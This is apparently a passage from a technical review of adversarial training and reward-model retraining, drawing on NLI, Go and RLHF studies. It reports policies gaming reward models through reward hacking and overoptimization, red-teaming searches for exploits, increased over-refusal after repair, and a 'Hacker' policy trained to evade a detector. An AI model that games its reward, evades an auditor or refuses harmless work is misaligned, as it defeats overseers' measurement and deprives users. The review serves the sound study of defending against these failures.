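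The workers also changed tactics. In a hand-labelled sample from *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), the share of successful statements that relied on numbers fell from 38% in the first round to 10% in the third, according to the paper's table, though its text gives 17%. The share that relied on word meanings rose from 13% to 27% over the same rounds. The paper describes this kind of shift as expected, since a model trained on the first round's data should handle numbers better, and workers then move on to whatever still fools it.

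When Nie and colleagues replaced some of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with an equal amount of data from these attacks, its accuracy on two standard NLI tests barely changed.

### Why ordinary accuracy rose in some studies and fell in others

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found that training on adversarial data can make a model worse on other questions. They randomly assigned crowd workers to two groups, both of which wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Workers in one group earned a bonus for fooling a model, while those in the other wrote questions without a model to fool. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

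Adversarial training helped on other adversarial questions. On questions that people in an earlier study had written to fool RoBERTa, it raised the share that RoBERTa answered exactly right from 12.8% to 21.9%. But on 9 of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions. On biomedical questions, it got 35.1% exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on the ones that had fooled it.

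This seems to have happened because the incentive to fool the model changed which questions people wrote. In held-out sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT did. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers learned to avoid them, and training data made up of the successful questions included few examples of an ordinary type of question.

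Selecting only the successful attacks made the problem worse. When Kaushik and colleagues sampled from all the questions workers wrote to fool BERT, including failed attempts, BERT scored 30.3% on the biomedical questions. Combining adversarial questions with the original training data also helped, though ordinary questions still gave better results on many datasets. Developers who retrain reward models only on successful exploits could have the same problem.

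In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected natural language inference data over twenty rounds, using ten passages. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. The researchers then trained models on each group's data and tested them on about 1,000 statements that experts had written about the same passages without trying to fool a model.

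Ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds. After twenty rounds, data from the group with the retrained target was best, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than ordinary data. It also beat data from the group with the fixed target, so retraining the target helped beyond any benefit of asking people to write difficult examples. The group with the retrained target also wrote the most varied statements, which fits the idea that workers had to keep finding new weaknesses.

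But the gain did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two other NLI datasets, models trained on any of the three groups' data did about as well as the starting model.

Differences in design could explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and ordinary data was also ahead at that point in the longer study by Wallace and colleagues. They also tested on sources that the models had not trained on. Wallace and colleagues measured their gain on passages already used in training, and their models had first trained on three large ordinary datasets. Adversarial data seems most likely to improve ordinary accuracy when it covers many kinds of failure and the test resembles the training material.

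### Filtering out injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue short story excerpts and trained a classifier to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. They wanted the classifier to almost never miss one. They trained it against three kinds of attack in turn. Contractors first wrote passages that included an injury but that the classifier accepted, and a language model then paraphrased these passages. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

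Contractors then attacked the final classifier. They took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13 for the original classifier, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures were old weaknesses rather than side effects of retraining.

These searches were new, but they used methods the classifier had already been trained against. Search times may have grown partly because the classifier had learned these contractors' habits or the style of tool-assisted writing. Using different tactics, members of the research team found passages describing more direct and serious injuries that the classifier failed to flag. Testing with new attacks can therefore underestimate the remaining risk if the attackers are all of the same kind as before.

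Adversarial training did not measurably change performance on ordinary stories. In a random sample containing 2,447 injurious passages, each of the four classifiers missed two or three. Their thresholds were so strict that each also wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. With so few misses to begin with, the test could hardly have shown an improvement.

### Rounds, variety and older data

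The results differ partly because the tests differed. Wallace and colleagues succeeded on ordinary statements about familiar passages, while the Go defence trained over nine rounds failed against an attack designed to beat the finished version. None of these studies combined many rounds, varied attacks and a final test against a strong new attack.

| Study | Rounds | Effect on ordinary performance | New searches for failures |
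|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues | 9 | Weaker at ordinary Go | A fresh adversary won 81% at 512 visits |
| Nie and colleagues | 3 | Almost none | Workers' success rate roughly halved by the third round |
| Kaushik and colleagues | 1 | Worse on most other datasets | None after retraining |
| Wallace and colleagues | 20 | Better on the same passages, no gain elsewhere | Workers fooled the retrained model less often over time |
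| Ziegler and colleagues | 3 | No measurable change | Failures took about twice as long to find |

More rounds seem useful mainly when they add new kinds of attack. More than a hundred people per group wrote Wallace and colleagues' twenty rounds of data, whereas nine rounds in Go produced close variants of one attack. This comparison is loose because the tasks and attackers were so different. The comparison between fixed and retrained targets is stronger evidence because both groups wrote the same number of statements over the same number of rounds.

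The value of keeping old attacks in the training data is harder to judge, because every study with several rounds kept them. The final KataGo still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, and Tseng and colleagues think the retained games probably helped. But no one trained a matching version without those games, so it is unclear how much KataGo would have forgotten. Keeping old attacks also did not stop new variants from working.

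Automated attacks make it possible to study many more rounds. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained text classifiers on 1,000 attacked examples per round in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, final version 2025). One attack uses gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds them to the end of a text. Some tasks use comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, similar to reward model training data.

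Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness, and their defences often carried over better to a new kind of attack. But for every model Howe and colleagues studied, up to about 14 billion parameters, the attack succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. They suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if that trend continues, but none of their models had reached that point.

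## Reward models retrained on fresh policy outputs

The simplest retraining loop adds labelled responses from the latest policy to the reward model's training data, without deliberately searching for exploits. After several rounds, the reward model might be hard to exploit, or the next policy might exploit it in another way.

Finding out requires measuring true quality throughout many training runs. Human judgements are too expensive for that, so the most detailed evidence comes from simulations.

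### A large reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as better, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then trained policies against a proxy, scored the policies' responses with both the proxy and the gold model, and found that with enough training the policies overoptimized the proxy.

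The gold model can score every checkpoint of every run, so the experimenters can see where the proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's. But the gold model is right by definition. If it and the proxy both overrate long answers, long answers count as good in the simulation. Gao and colleagues say this correlation between reward models is one reason their results might not transfer to real settings. The labels in their study are also perfectly consistent, unlike people's, so Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the pairs in some of their own simulations to imitate human disagreement.

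### The predicted gain from more rounds

Gao and colleagues did not test repeated retraining, but they derived a prediction for it. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started from. When they trained a policy by reinforcement learning against one fixed proxy, its gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization pulls it back down. Suppose developers cover the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then adds $(d/k)\,(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, and the sum is

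$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The gain from $k$ rounds over a single round is $\beta d\log k$. A second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth $0.29\,\beta d$, so returns diminish but never reach zero. Retraining does not reduce the losses that $\alpha$ already includes, such as those from random noise in the scores.

The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds. It cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the formula would then give an arbitrarily high score. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become too short, but they do not know how short.

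### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues retrained reward models over repeated rounds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies 70 or 160 million, and their policy 410 million. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy on these comparisons, starting from the same base model each time, and trained a policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

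The KL penalty was only 0.0001 per nat. A policy 200 nats from its starting point lost 0.02 from its average reward, so the penalty did almost nothing to prevent overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated most settings with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 instructions it had not trained on.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and fell below zero. In the fourth, it stayed positive at those distances with every tested method of combining data, provided each policy started afresh. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round. For most methods, the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every design.

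Average scores can hide part of the remaining disagreement, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both to the same mean and variance and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. In every round, the discrepancy rose again as the policy moved far from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round. A rise is a sign of growing disagreement, but a low value is only weak evidence of agreement because the measure ignores which response received which score. A proxy that ranked responses backwards could still produce a matching distribution.

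### More data and fresher data

From the second round on, developers have to decide what to do with old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried keeping all of them, using only the latest 1,000, and drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Keeping all of them gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data, and requiring the sample to cover every prompt exactly once made little difference.

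Keeping old comparisons probably helped the reward model mostly by giving it more training data, rather than by covering old exploits. By the fourth round, keeping everything meant training on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. When the amount of data was equal, mixing in old comparisons helped only slightly.

The experiments of Gao and colleagues also suggest that 1,000 comparisons are very few, since their reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. One pass over four times as much data substantially improved the gold score, but four passes over the same data did not. The threshold may differ for other models, but a reward model trained on so little data would benefit from almost any additional comparisons.

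Fresh data also helped. The proxy that used only the latest comparisons had no more data in the fourth round than in the first, yet the policy trained against it avoided the first-round collapse. The main difference was that the fourth-round comparisons came from a policy already trained against earlier proxies. This is the only setting for which Wolf and colleagues had just four seeds, but the effect was large.

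Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a similar comparison with human judges. They trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only responses from early models, while the second used equal parts of those responses, responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from policies trained in later rounds. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowd workers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

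The amount of data cannot explain that result, but closing exploits is only one of the remaining explanations. Bai and colleagues collected fresh responses mainly because their reward models had seen few very good answers and ranked them unreliably. Their final reward model matched human preferences on 74% of comparisons between early responses and 67% of comparisons between responses from later policies. A reward model that learned to tell good answers from better ones could have improved the policy even if it was no harder to exploit.

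### Combining old reward models

Developers can keep old reward models instead of old data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the weights of the proxies from all rounds, averaging their scores, and taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter proxies, neither kind of averaging clearly beat using the newest proxy alone, and both did worse than keeping all the data. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did much better and came close to keeping all the data by the fourth round.

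Weight averaging helps image classifiers more reliably, but it usually combines nearby checkpoints from one training run. The proxies in this experiment were trained on responses from different policies, so an average over all four rounds gives three quarters of its weight to proxies that never trained on the latest policy's responses. The result is therefore weak evidence about averaging several reward models trained on the same data.

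### Policies that cannot recover

The choice of starting point for each new policy mattered even more. Restarting each round from the original policy, which had been trained only on example answers, was safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, the new policy overoptimized again in the second round, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

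The reward models were probably not the main problem, since policies that started afresh improved every round with the same sampling method. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses became less varied. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, so once a policy has settled on one bad style, a corrected reward model can do little to change it. Such a policy also produces pairs of similar responses, which are uninformative to compare. Bai and colleagues were also concerned about this loss of variety, and collected data from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

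As a compromise, each round started from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. The average gold score then improved steadily, particularly with the larger proxies, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy most closely matches the formula of Gao and colleagues, which adds the distances from each round. This design failed, but its rounds ran well past the point where quality began to fall, so the failure does not refute the formula. A developer who wants to build on earlier policies would need to end each round before that point.

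### Each new policy as a fresh attack

Every policy in these experiments trained to raise the score of a reward model that was already finished. Each round was therefore a new attack on the reward model, not just a test on unseen inputs, so the simulations show reward models becoming harder for newly trained policies to exploit.

Starting each policy from the original weights also makes the test somewhat more demanding than the rounds in Go, where each adversary inherited its predecessor's weights. The new policy has not already learned the last exploit, although it may well find it again. The gold scores measure how much overoptimization is left, but not whether it comes from an old exploit, a variation on one, or something new.

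All these searches used PPO with the same settings, and a different optimizer could produce a different result. In single-round experiments, Coste and colleagues found that using the lowest score from several reward models prevented overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, but only reduced it under PPO without a KL penalty. Tseng and colleagues tuned an attack to the final KataGo, but no one did the same for the final reward models of Wolf and colleagues.

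Another limitation is that the models were small. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion, which is some evidence that policy size matters little. But they tested only those two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model. More capable policies might not follow the trends they measured.

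More rounds might not settle the matter either. Wolf and colleagues describe the end point that retraining would ideally reach, using a concept called performative stability:

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^{*})}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $\ell$ is its training loss, and $\mathcal{D}(\phi^{*})$ is the distribution of prompts and responses produced by training a policy against the reward model $\phi^{*}$. The reward model $\phi^{*}$ is stable, meaning that retraining it on the new policy's responses would return the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees steady progress towards a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. PPO generally violates this condition, because a slight shift in scores can lead the policy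 to a very different kind of answer. A stable reward model could still be wrong, since it only has to fit the new policy's responses as well as a model of its size can.

### Two reward models from separate halves of the data

Bai and colleagues tested for overoptimization without a gold model or new human judgements. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The scores were close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, and the difference grew. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

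The second reward model works like a held-out test set, and a developer could use it to decide when to stop training the policy. It detects errors that depend on which half of the data a reward model was trained on. It misses errors that both reward models share, for example because the same crowd workers liked confident answers or because both models started from the same language model. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Because of it, the two models' scores probably separate only after overoptimization has begun.

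They also compared their final reward model's predictions with people's choices. Although they had retrained this model on fresh responses about once a week, it still substantially overestimated how much the policy improved during training. Much of the error arose because the crowd workers' conversations differed from the training prompts. Exploits could account for some of the rest, but the comparison does not isolate them.

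Earlier in the project, policies had begun to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had asked crowd workers to pick the more harmful of two responses in sensitive conversations, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent answer would look like. Fresh comparisons collected in the same way would have had the same gap. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training the policy on more prompts that asked for help, and they proposed asking workers to pick the best response in future.

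### Reports from production

Companies that retrain reward models for their products usually change the prompts, the amount of data, the policy and the training algorithm at the same time. Continued improvement in the product therefore shows that the process is workable, but not how much the retrained reward models contributed. A reported failure can be more informative, because one clear case can show that overoptimization can persist through many rounds of retraining.

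*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Before each new version, annotators compared responses from the latest one. Meta checked its reward models against a more general one trained on public data and saw no divergence between their scores. *Llama 2* suggests that the regular updates may have helped prevent divergence, but Meta had no version without updates to compare against. The general reward model could also have the same weaknesses as Meta's own. Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge than with Meta's reward models.

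The third version of Llama 2, which was trained only on the best responses from the version before it, also got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions largely solved the problem. This resembles the advantage of keeping old comparisons when retraining a reward model, but here the old data was used to train the policy, and *Llama 2* gives no figures for the effect.

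Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report a clearer failure in *CharacterFlywheel*. They developed 15 versions of a model for social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, refreshing the reward models' data as they went. For each release, they randomly assigned some users to the new model and others to the current one and compared the two groups' chatbot use over seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use.

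Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it did so 43.7% of the time. People who used the chatbots at all used them 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations that supplied the reward model's training data. But poor transfer to other prompts doesn't fully explain the failure, because the reward model predicted a large improvement for real users, and their use fell.

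After this they kept the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, with a target of 60%. That limit is a form of early stopping, but it is based largely on one failure. The user tests are properly randomized, but they compare successive versions, not a retrained reward model with an old one. The tests also measure usage, which can rise for reasons other than better answers.

Some recent systems correct the reward model while the policy is still training. *Cooper* (2025) updates the two together, using rules that rarely mark a wrong answer as correct, and reports less reward hacking. This approach is closer to adversarial training of image classifiers than retraining between rounds, but it needs answers that a rule can check.

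*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular audits of the policy's behavior during agent training. Developers use the findings to repair the training environments, and a grader sets the reward for any confirmed exploit to zero. The share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout training. That figure excludes exploits that the audits and the grader missed, and with no comparison run, it is unclear how high the share would have been without these measures.

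In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a language model read a sample of the policy's responses every five training steps and could add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to overrate. In a counselling task, the policy trained on the reward model alone scored 3.39 on a separate benchmark, and the policy trained with the penalties scored 3.84, even though the reward model gave the first policy a slightly higher score. The reward model stayed fixed in this comparison, so the gain came entirely from the penalties. When the researchers instead incorporated the discovered habits into the reward model's training data, a new policy exploited that model too.

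## Preference reward models retrained on the exploits found against them

When developers search a reward model for exploits and retrain it on what they find, the retrained model usually resists the same search. Other searches still succeed fairly often, and in the one study that listed the exploits a new policy used after retraining, some of the old ones remained.

### Searching where two reward models disagree

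Bukharin and colleagues, who use a second reward model to find responses that the target overrates, call their method Adv-RM. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, their attacking policy earns

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ between 8 and 12.

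The large weight keeps the search away from responses that both models score highly. Suppose the threshold is 0, response A scores 4 with the target and 1 with the second model, and response B scores 0.5 and −2. With $\lambda=1$, A earns 3 and B earns 2.5, so the policy would learn to write A, which may be a good response. With $\lambda=10$, A earns −6 and B earns 20.5, so the policy would learn to write B. In simulations with a gold reward model, the full method succeeded in 93% of attacks, compared with 16% when both models had equal weight. An attack counted as a success if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

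To build the retraining data, Bukharin and colleagues keep only responses on which the two models disagree far more than usual. They pair each one with an ordinary response that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary response as better. This label is right only if strong disagreement is a sign of poor quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacking policy's responses, which makes the rule reasonable for the extreme cases it applies to.

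Some labels would still be doubtful. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large published reward models and asked people to compare the paired responses. They agreed that the attacking response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases.

One of the three reward models overrated answers that repeat the prompt, another rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on the others, so a fixed set of exploits found against one model may be of little use for retraining another.

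### Two rounds and about a thousand pairs

For the defence, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters. After two rounds of retraining from scratch, the attack stopped working.

This attack is new in that the attacking policy trains against the finished reward model, but the search method stays the same. It can only find responses that the second reward model scores low, so it misses any type of response that both models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The Go program KataGo also learned to beat the adversaries it trained on, but an adversary trained from a different starting point still won most games against it.

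Ordinary policy training is a better check, since it searches for high scores without a second model's help. With reward models trained on real preference data, policies trained against an Adv-RM reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one, as judged by other language models. In the simulated setting, the best policy was only slightly better than the best one from conventional training, so the benefit was mainly that quality held up for longer. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as conventional training.

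Bukharin and colleagues did not hold out any kind of exploit from the retraining data, so they did not test new kinds separately. A later policy could have found a new kind of exploit, but they did not classify what the later policies did wrong.

In simulation, adding about 1,000 exploit pairs produced the best final policies, and adding more made them worse. A third round of attack and retraining helped little. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the exploit pairs are not very diverse, so using many of them leads to overfitting, but they did not test this.

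At least two other explanations fit the same curve. A larger set could contain more wrong labels, or it could crowd out ordinary comparisons, much as the questions written to fool BERT in the study by Kaushik and colleagues left out ordinary types of question. The curve shows only the policy's final quality, so it cannot distinguish between the three explanations, but other tests could. If the reward model overfits the exploit pairs, its accuracy on them should rise above its accuracy on similar pairs it has not seen. If the labels are wrong, people who check the added pairs should disagree with many of them. If ordinary comparisons are being crowded out, adding more of them in proportion should remove the harm.

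### Repairing the policy as well

In a study of harmful requests, the same search also failed when repeated after a single repair. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model compose the requests from a fixed list of topics, personas, goals and tactics, and write a harmful and a safe answer to each. An attempt exposed a weakness if the policy gave a harmful answer, the reward model scored a harmful answer too high, or both. The search favoured combinations that had worked before.

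Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on the failures, mixed with general preference data, and then trained the policy against it. The share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% before the repair to 4.3% in a second search afterwards. They describe the remaining failures as different in kind, often cases where people could disagree about what counts as harmful.

This is strong evidence about the combined system under a new attack of the same design. It is much weaker evidence about the reward model, because the 4.3% does not separate the reward model's failures from the policy's. A policy that refuses almost every such request would lower the rate even if the reward model had barely improved. The second search also used the same list of topics and tactics as the first.

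The repaired policy refused 10% of harmless requests in a standard test, up from 7%. When Liang and colleagues left out the training data meant to prevent needless refusals, it refused 19%. Retraining on exploits alone can evidently make a system refuse too many harmless requests.

### Attacks left out of training

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran the clearest test of new kinds of attack by training reward models against one kind of text edit and attacking them with others. Their training method resembles adversarial training of image classifiers more closely than Adv-RM does, because it makes a new edited version of every response as training goes on. It then adds a penalty if the edit raised the score.

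A search program edited the worse of two responses until it outscored the better one, for up to 512 steps. The edits were simple changes to characters and words, word swaps chosen using the reward model's gradients, or plausible word swaps proposed by another language model. Another attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeded if the score rose. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

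| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Robustness partly carried over to other kinds of edit. Training against gradient-guided swaps lowered the success rate of simple edits by about 20 points, almost as much as training on simple edits did. Training on inserted sentences, which look nothing like misspellings, still lowered the success rate of simple edits by 8 points.

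No model was trained on plausible word swaps, and attacks using them still succeeded at least 96% of the time. The combined training did raise the average number of steps per attack from 49 to 83, counting each failed attack as 512. Tamber and colleagues warn that the same reward models look much more robust when attacks are limited to fewer steps. Some of the successful attacks may also be harmless, since a swap can replace a wrong word with a right one.

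Robustness to these edits helped somewhat in policy training. Tamber and colleagues trained policies against the ordinary reward model and against the combined one, and a language model compared the results. Policies from the medium-strength combined reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% at the lower of two KL penalties, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% at the higher. They also drifted less from the starting policy. Each run was a fresh search against a finished reward model, but the comparison covers only the final policies, so it cannot show whether overoptimization would have set in later.

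Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, report a test that looks similar but is less demanding. Their search writes a response one token at a time. At each step it considers a policy's five most likely next tokens and favours the one that moves the reward model's score furthest in the wrong direction. The search looks for good responses that score too low when the policy was trained to give good answers, and for bad responses that score too high when the policy was trained on reversed preferences. In one case the reward model scored a garbled refusal at −1.2 and a harmful answer to the same question at 2.1.

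Most other methods ignore good responses that score too low, because a policy cannot exploit these errors to raise its reward. But the low scores still steer the policy away from answers it should give.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to 5% of their training pairs, added the failures to the original data, enlarging it by about 10%, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They had a language model alter unseen test responses by padding them, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling them. On average, the alterations lowered the retrained model's accuracy less than the original model's, although the retrained model did slightly worse than the original on capitalization.

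These inputs are unseen, but the kinds of exploit are only partly new. The examples that Pathmanathan and Huang print from their search include responses with stray capitals, padded responses and misspelled ones, so the retraining data already contained some of the kinds of exploit that the test measured. They did not run their search again on the retrained reward model. They trained policies on it, which a language model rated as less harmful, but they did not continue training until quality declined.

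Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, differences that could easily be chance with 512 test pairs. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone takes less compute, but on the second dataset it reduced accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Preserving ordinary accuracy there required keeping the old comparisons in the training data.

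### Retraining on a list of known habits

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* provides the most direct evidence against general robustness. After 200 training steps in the counselling task, its method, Dynalize, had a list of 20 habits that the reward model seemed to overrate. The researchers used this list to build the extra pairs for retraining.

In each pair, the rejected reply showed at least one habit on the list. The preferred reply to the same message showed none, and the original reward model scored it in the top quarter. On a test set of ordinary comparisons, the original reward model was right 78.48% of the time and the new one 78.61%.

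The researchers then trained a new policy against the retrained reward model. The policy's score under that model kept rising, while its quality on a separate benchmark of simulated counselling sessions rose and then fell, as it had with the original reward model. This fresh search could find both old and new exploits, and the retrained reward model did not withstand it.

The test accuracy barely measures how well the reward model handles exploits, because ordinary comparisons may contain few of them. The paper does not report a test on unseen exploit pairs, so it is unclear whether the reward model learned to recognize the listed habits from the retraining pairs.

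The way the data was built could also have limited the result. The original reward model helped choose the preferred replies, so any bias not yet on the list could pass into the new training data. If the old model overrated flattery, for example, replies in its top quarter would tend to flatter, and the new pairs would mark them as better.

The labels are also a blunt way to correct overuse. According to the paper, opening a reply with "Okay" is harmful only when most replies do it. Without penalties, about 60% of replies came to begin this way. A reward model that scores one reply at a time has no information about how often the policy uses a phrase, so it must either accept the phrase everywhere or penalize it everywhere, including where it is appropriate.

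### The exploits before and after

The paper describes the new policy's exploits as mostly different from the old ones. This suggests that the reward model learned the listed types of exploit, not just the particular replies it saw, and that the policy had to find others. The full descriptions in the appendix support this only in part, because six of the 15 exploits listed for the retrained reward model closely match entries on the original list.

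| Habit | Entry on the original list | Entries after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions at once | Stacked multi-part questions | Stacked multi-part questions; Expanding single question into multi-part chain |
| Repeating the patient's words before a question | Excessive reflective restatement before question | Excessive restatement before question; Reflective restatement before question |
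| Explaining the science unasked | Unprompted psychoeducation mini-lecture | Over-explaining clinical rationale |
| Offering a menu of answers | Either/or option menu framing | Stacking multiple choice options in questions |

Four more entries are loosely related to old ones, such as reading too much into what a patient said. The other five have no clear counterpart. They include praising patients for their "useful" insights, asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it, and ending a conversation with a single word such as "Night."

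The retraining may have caused that last habit. Many entries on the original list concern padding, so the replies with none of the listed habits were probably shorter on average. A reward model trained to prefer them could have learned to overrate brevity.

A second comparison makes "mostly different" even less informative. The researchers also ran Dynalize on whole conversations with the original reward model. That run produced 13 entries, about six of which again closely match the original list. If two runs with the same reward model agree on only about half their entries, a similar overlap after retraining does not show that retraining changed which exploits were available. The setups do differ, however, because the policy in the whole-conversation run had to continue its own conversations, and the list for the retrained model came from a run with a corrected filter for proposed entries.

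All three lists record only what a language model flagged in small samples, while its penalties were already discouraging the policy from some habits. A better measure would be how often each of the 20 original habits appears in replies from a policy trained on the retrained reward model alone. The paper gives these rates for the original reward model but not for the retrained one. A sharp drop would mean that the reward model had learned the types and that the repeated entries were remnants, while unchanged rates would mean that the extra pairs had taught it very little.

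The evidence therefore supports the claim that this retraining did not produce general robustness, but not that the reward model had learned the old exploits as types. It also comes from a single retraining on one task with a frozen exploit set. Adv-RM needed two rounds before its own search failed, and no one has tried a second round with the Dynalize pairs.

### Penalties and detectors outside the reward model

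Developers can instead leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores. In Dynalize, a smaller language model checks every reply during training against a list of penalized habits, and each habit it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. The list can gain at most one habit every five steps, and a habit comes off the list once the policy stops showing it.

At the end of training without penalties, over 90% of replies showed at least one listed habit, and replies averaged more than four. With penalties, they averaged fewer than two. Penalties also helped outside counselling. In a creative writing task, the benchmark score late in training was 60.8 with penalties and 56.0 without.

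However, the corrections seem quite specific. Replies opening with "Okay" spread as fast as they did without penalties until the list included an entry that explicitly covered them. Dynalize can adapt to a new exploit within a few steps, but only after the exploit has spread far enough to be noticed.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a separate detector before the final policy starts. An attacking policy, the Hacker, learns to score highly with a frozen reward model while avoiding detection. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. The two train in alternation, and the Auditor keeps seeing some older exploits that it had missed. The final policy then trains on the reward

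$$R_{\text{gated}} = R\cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=2$, a response that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward. One at 20% keeps 4%.

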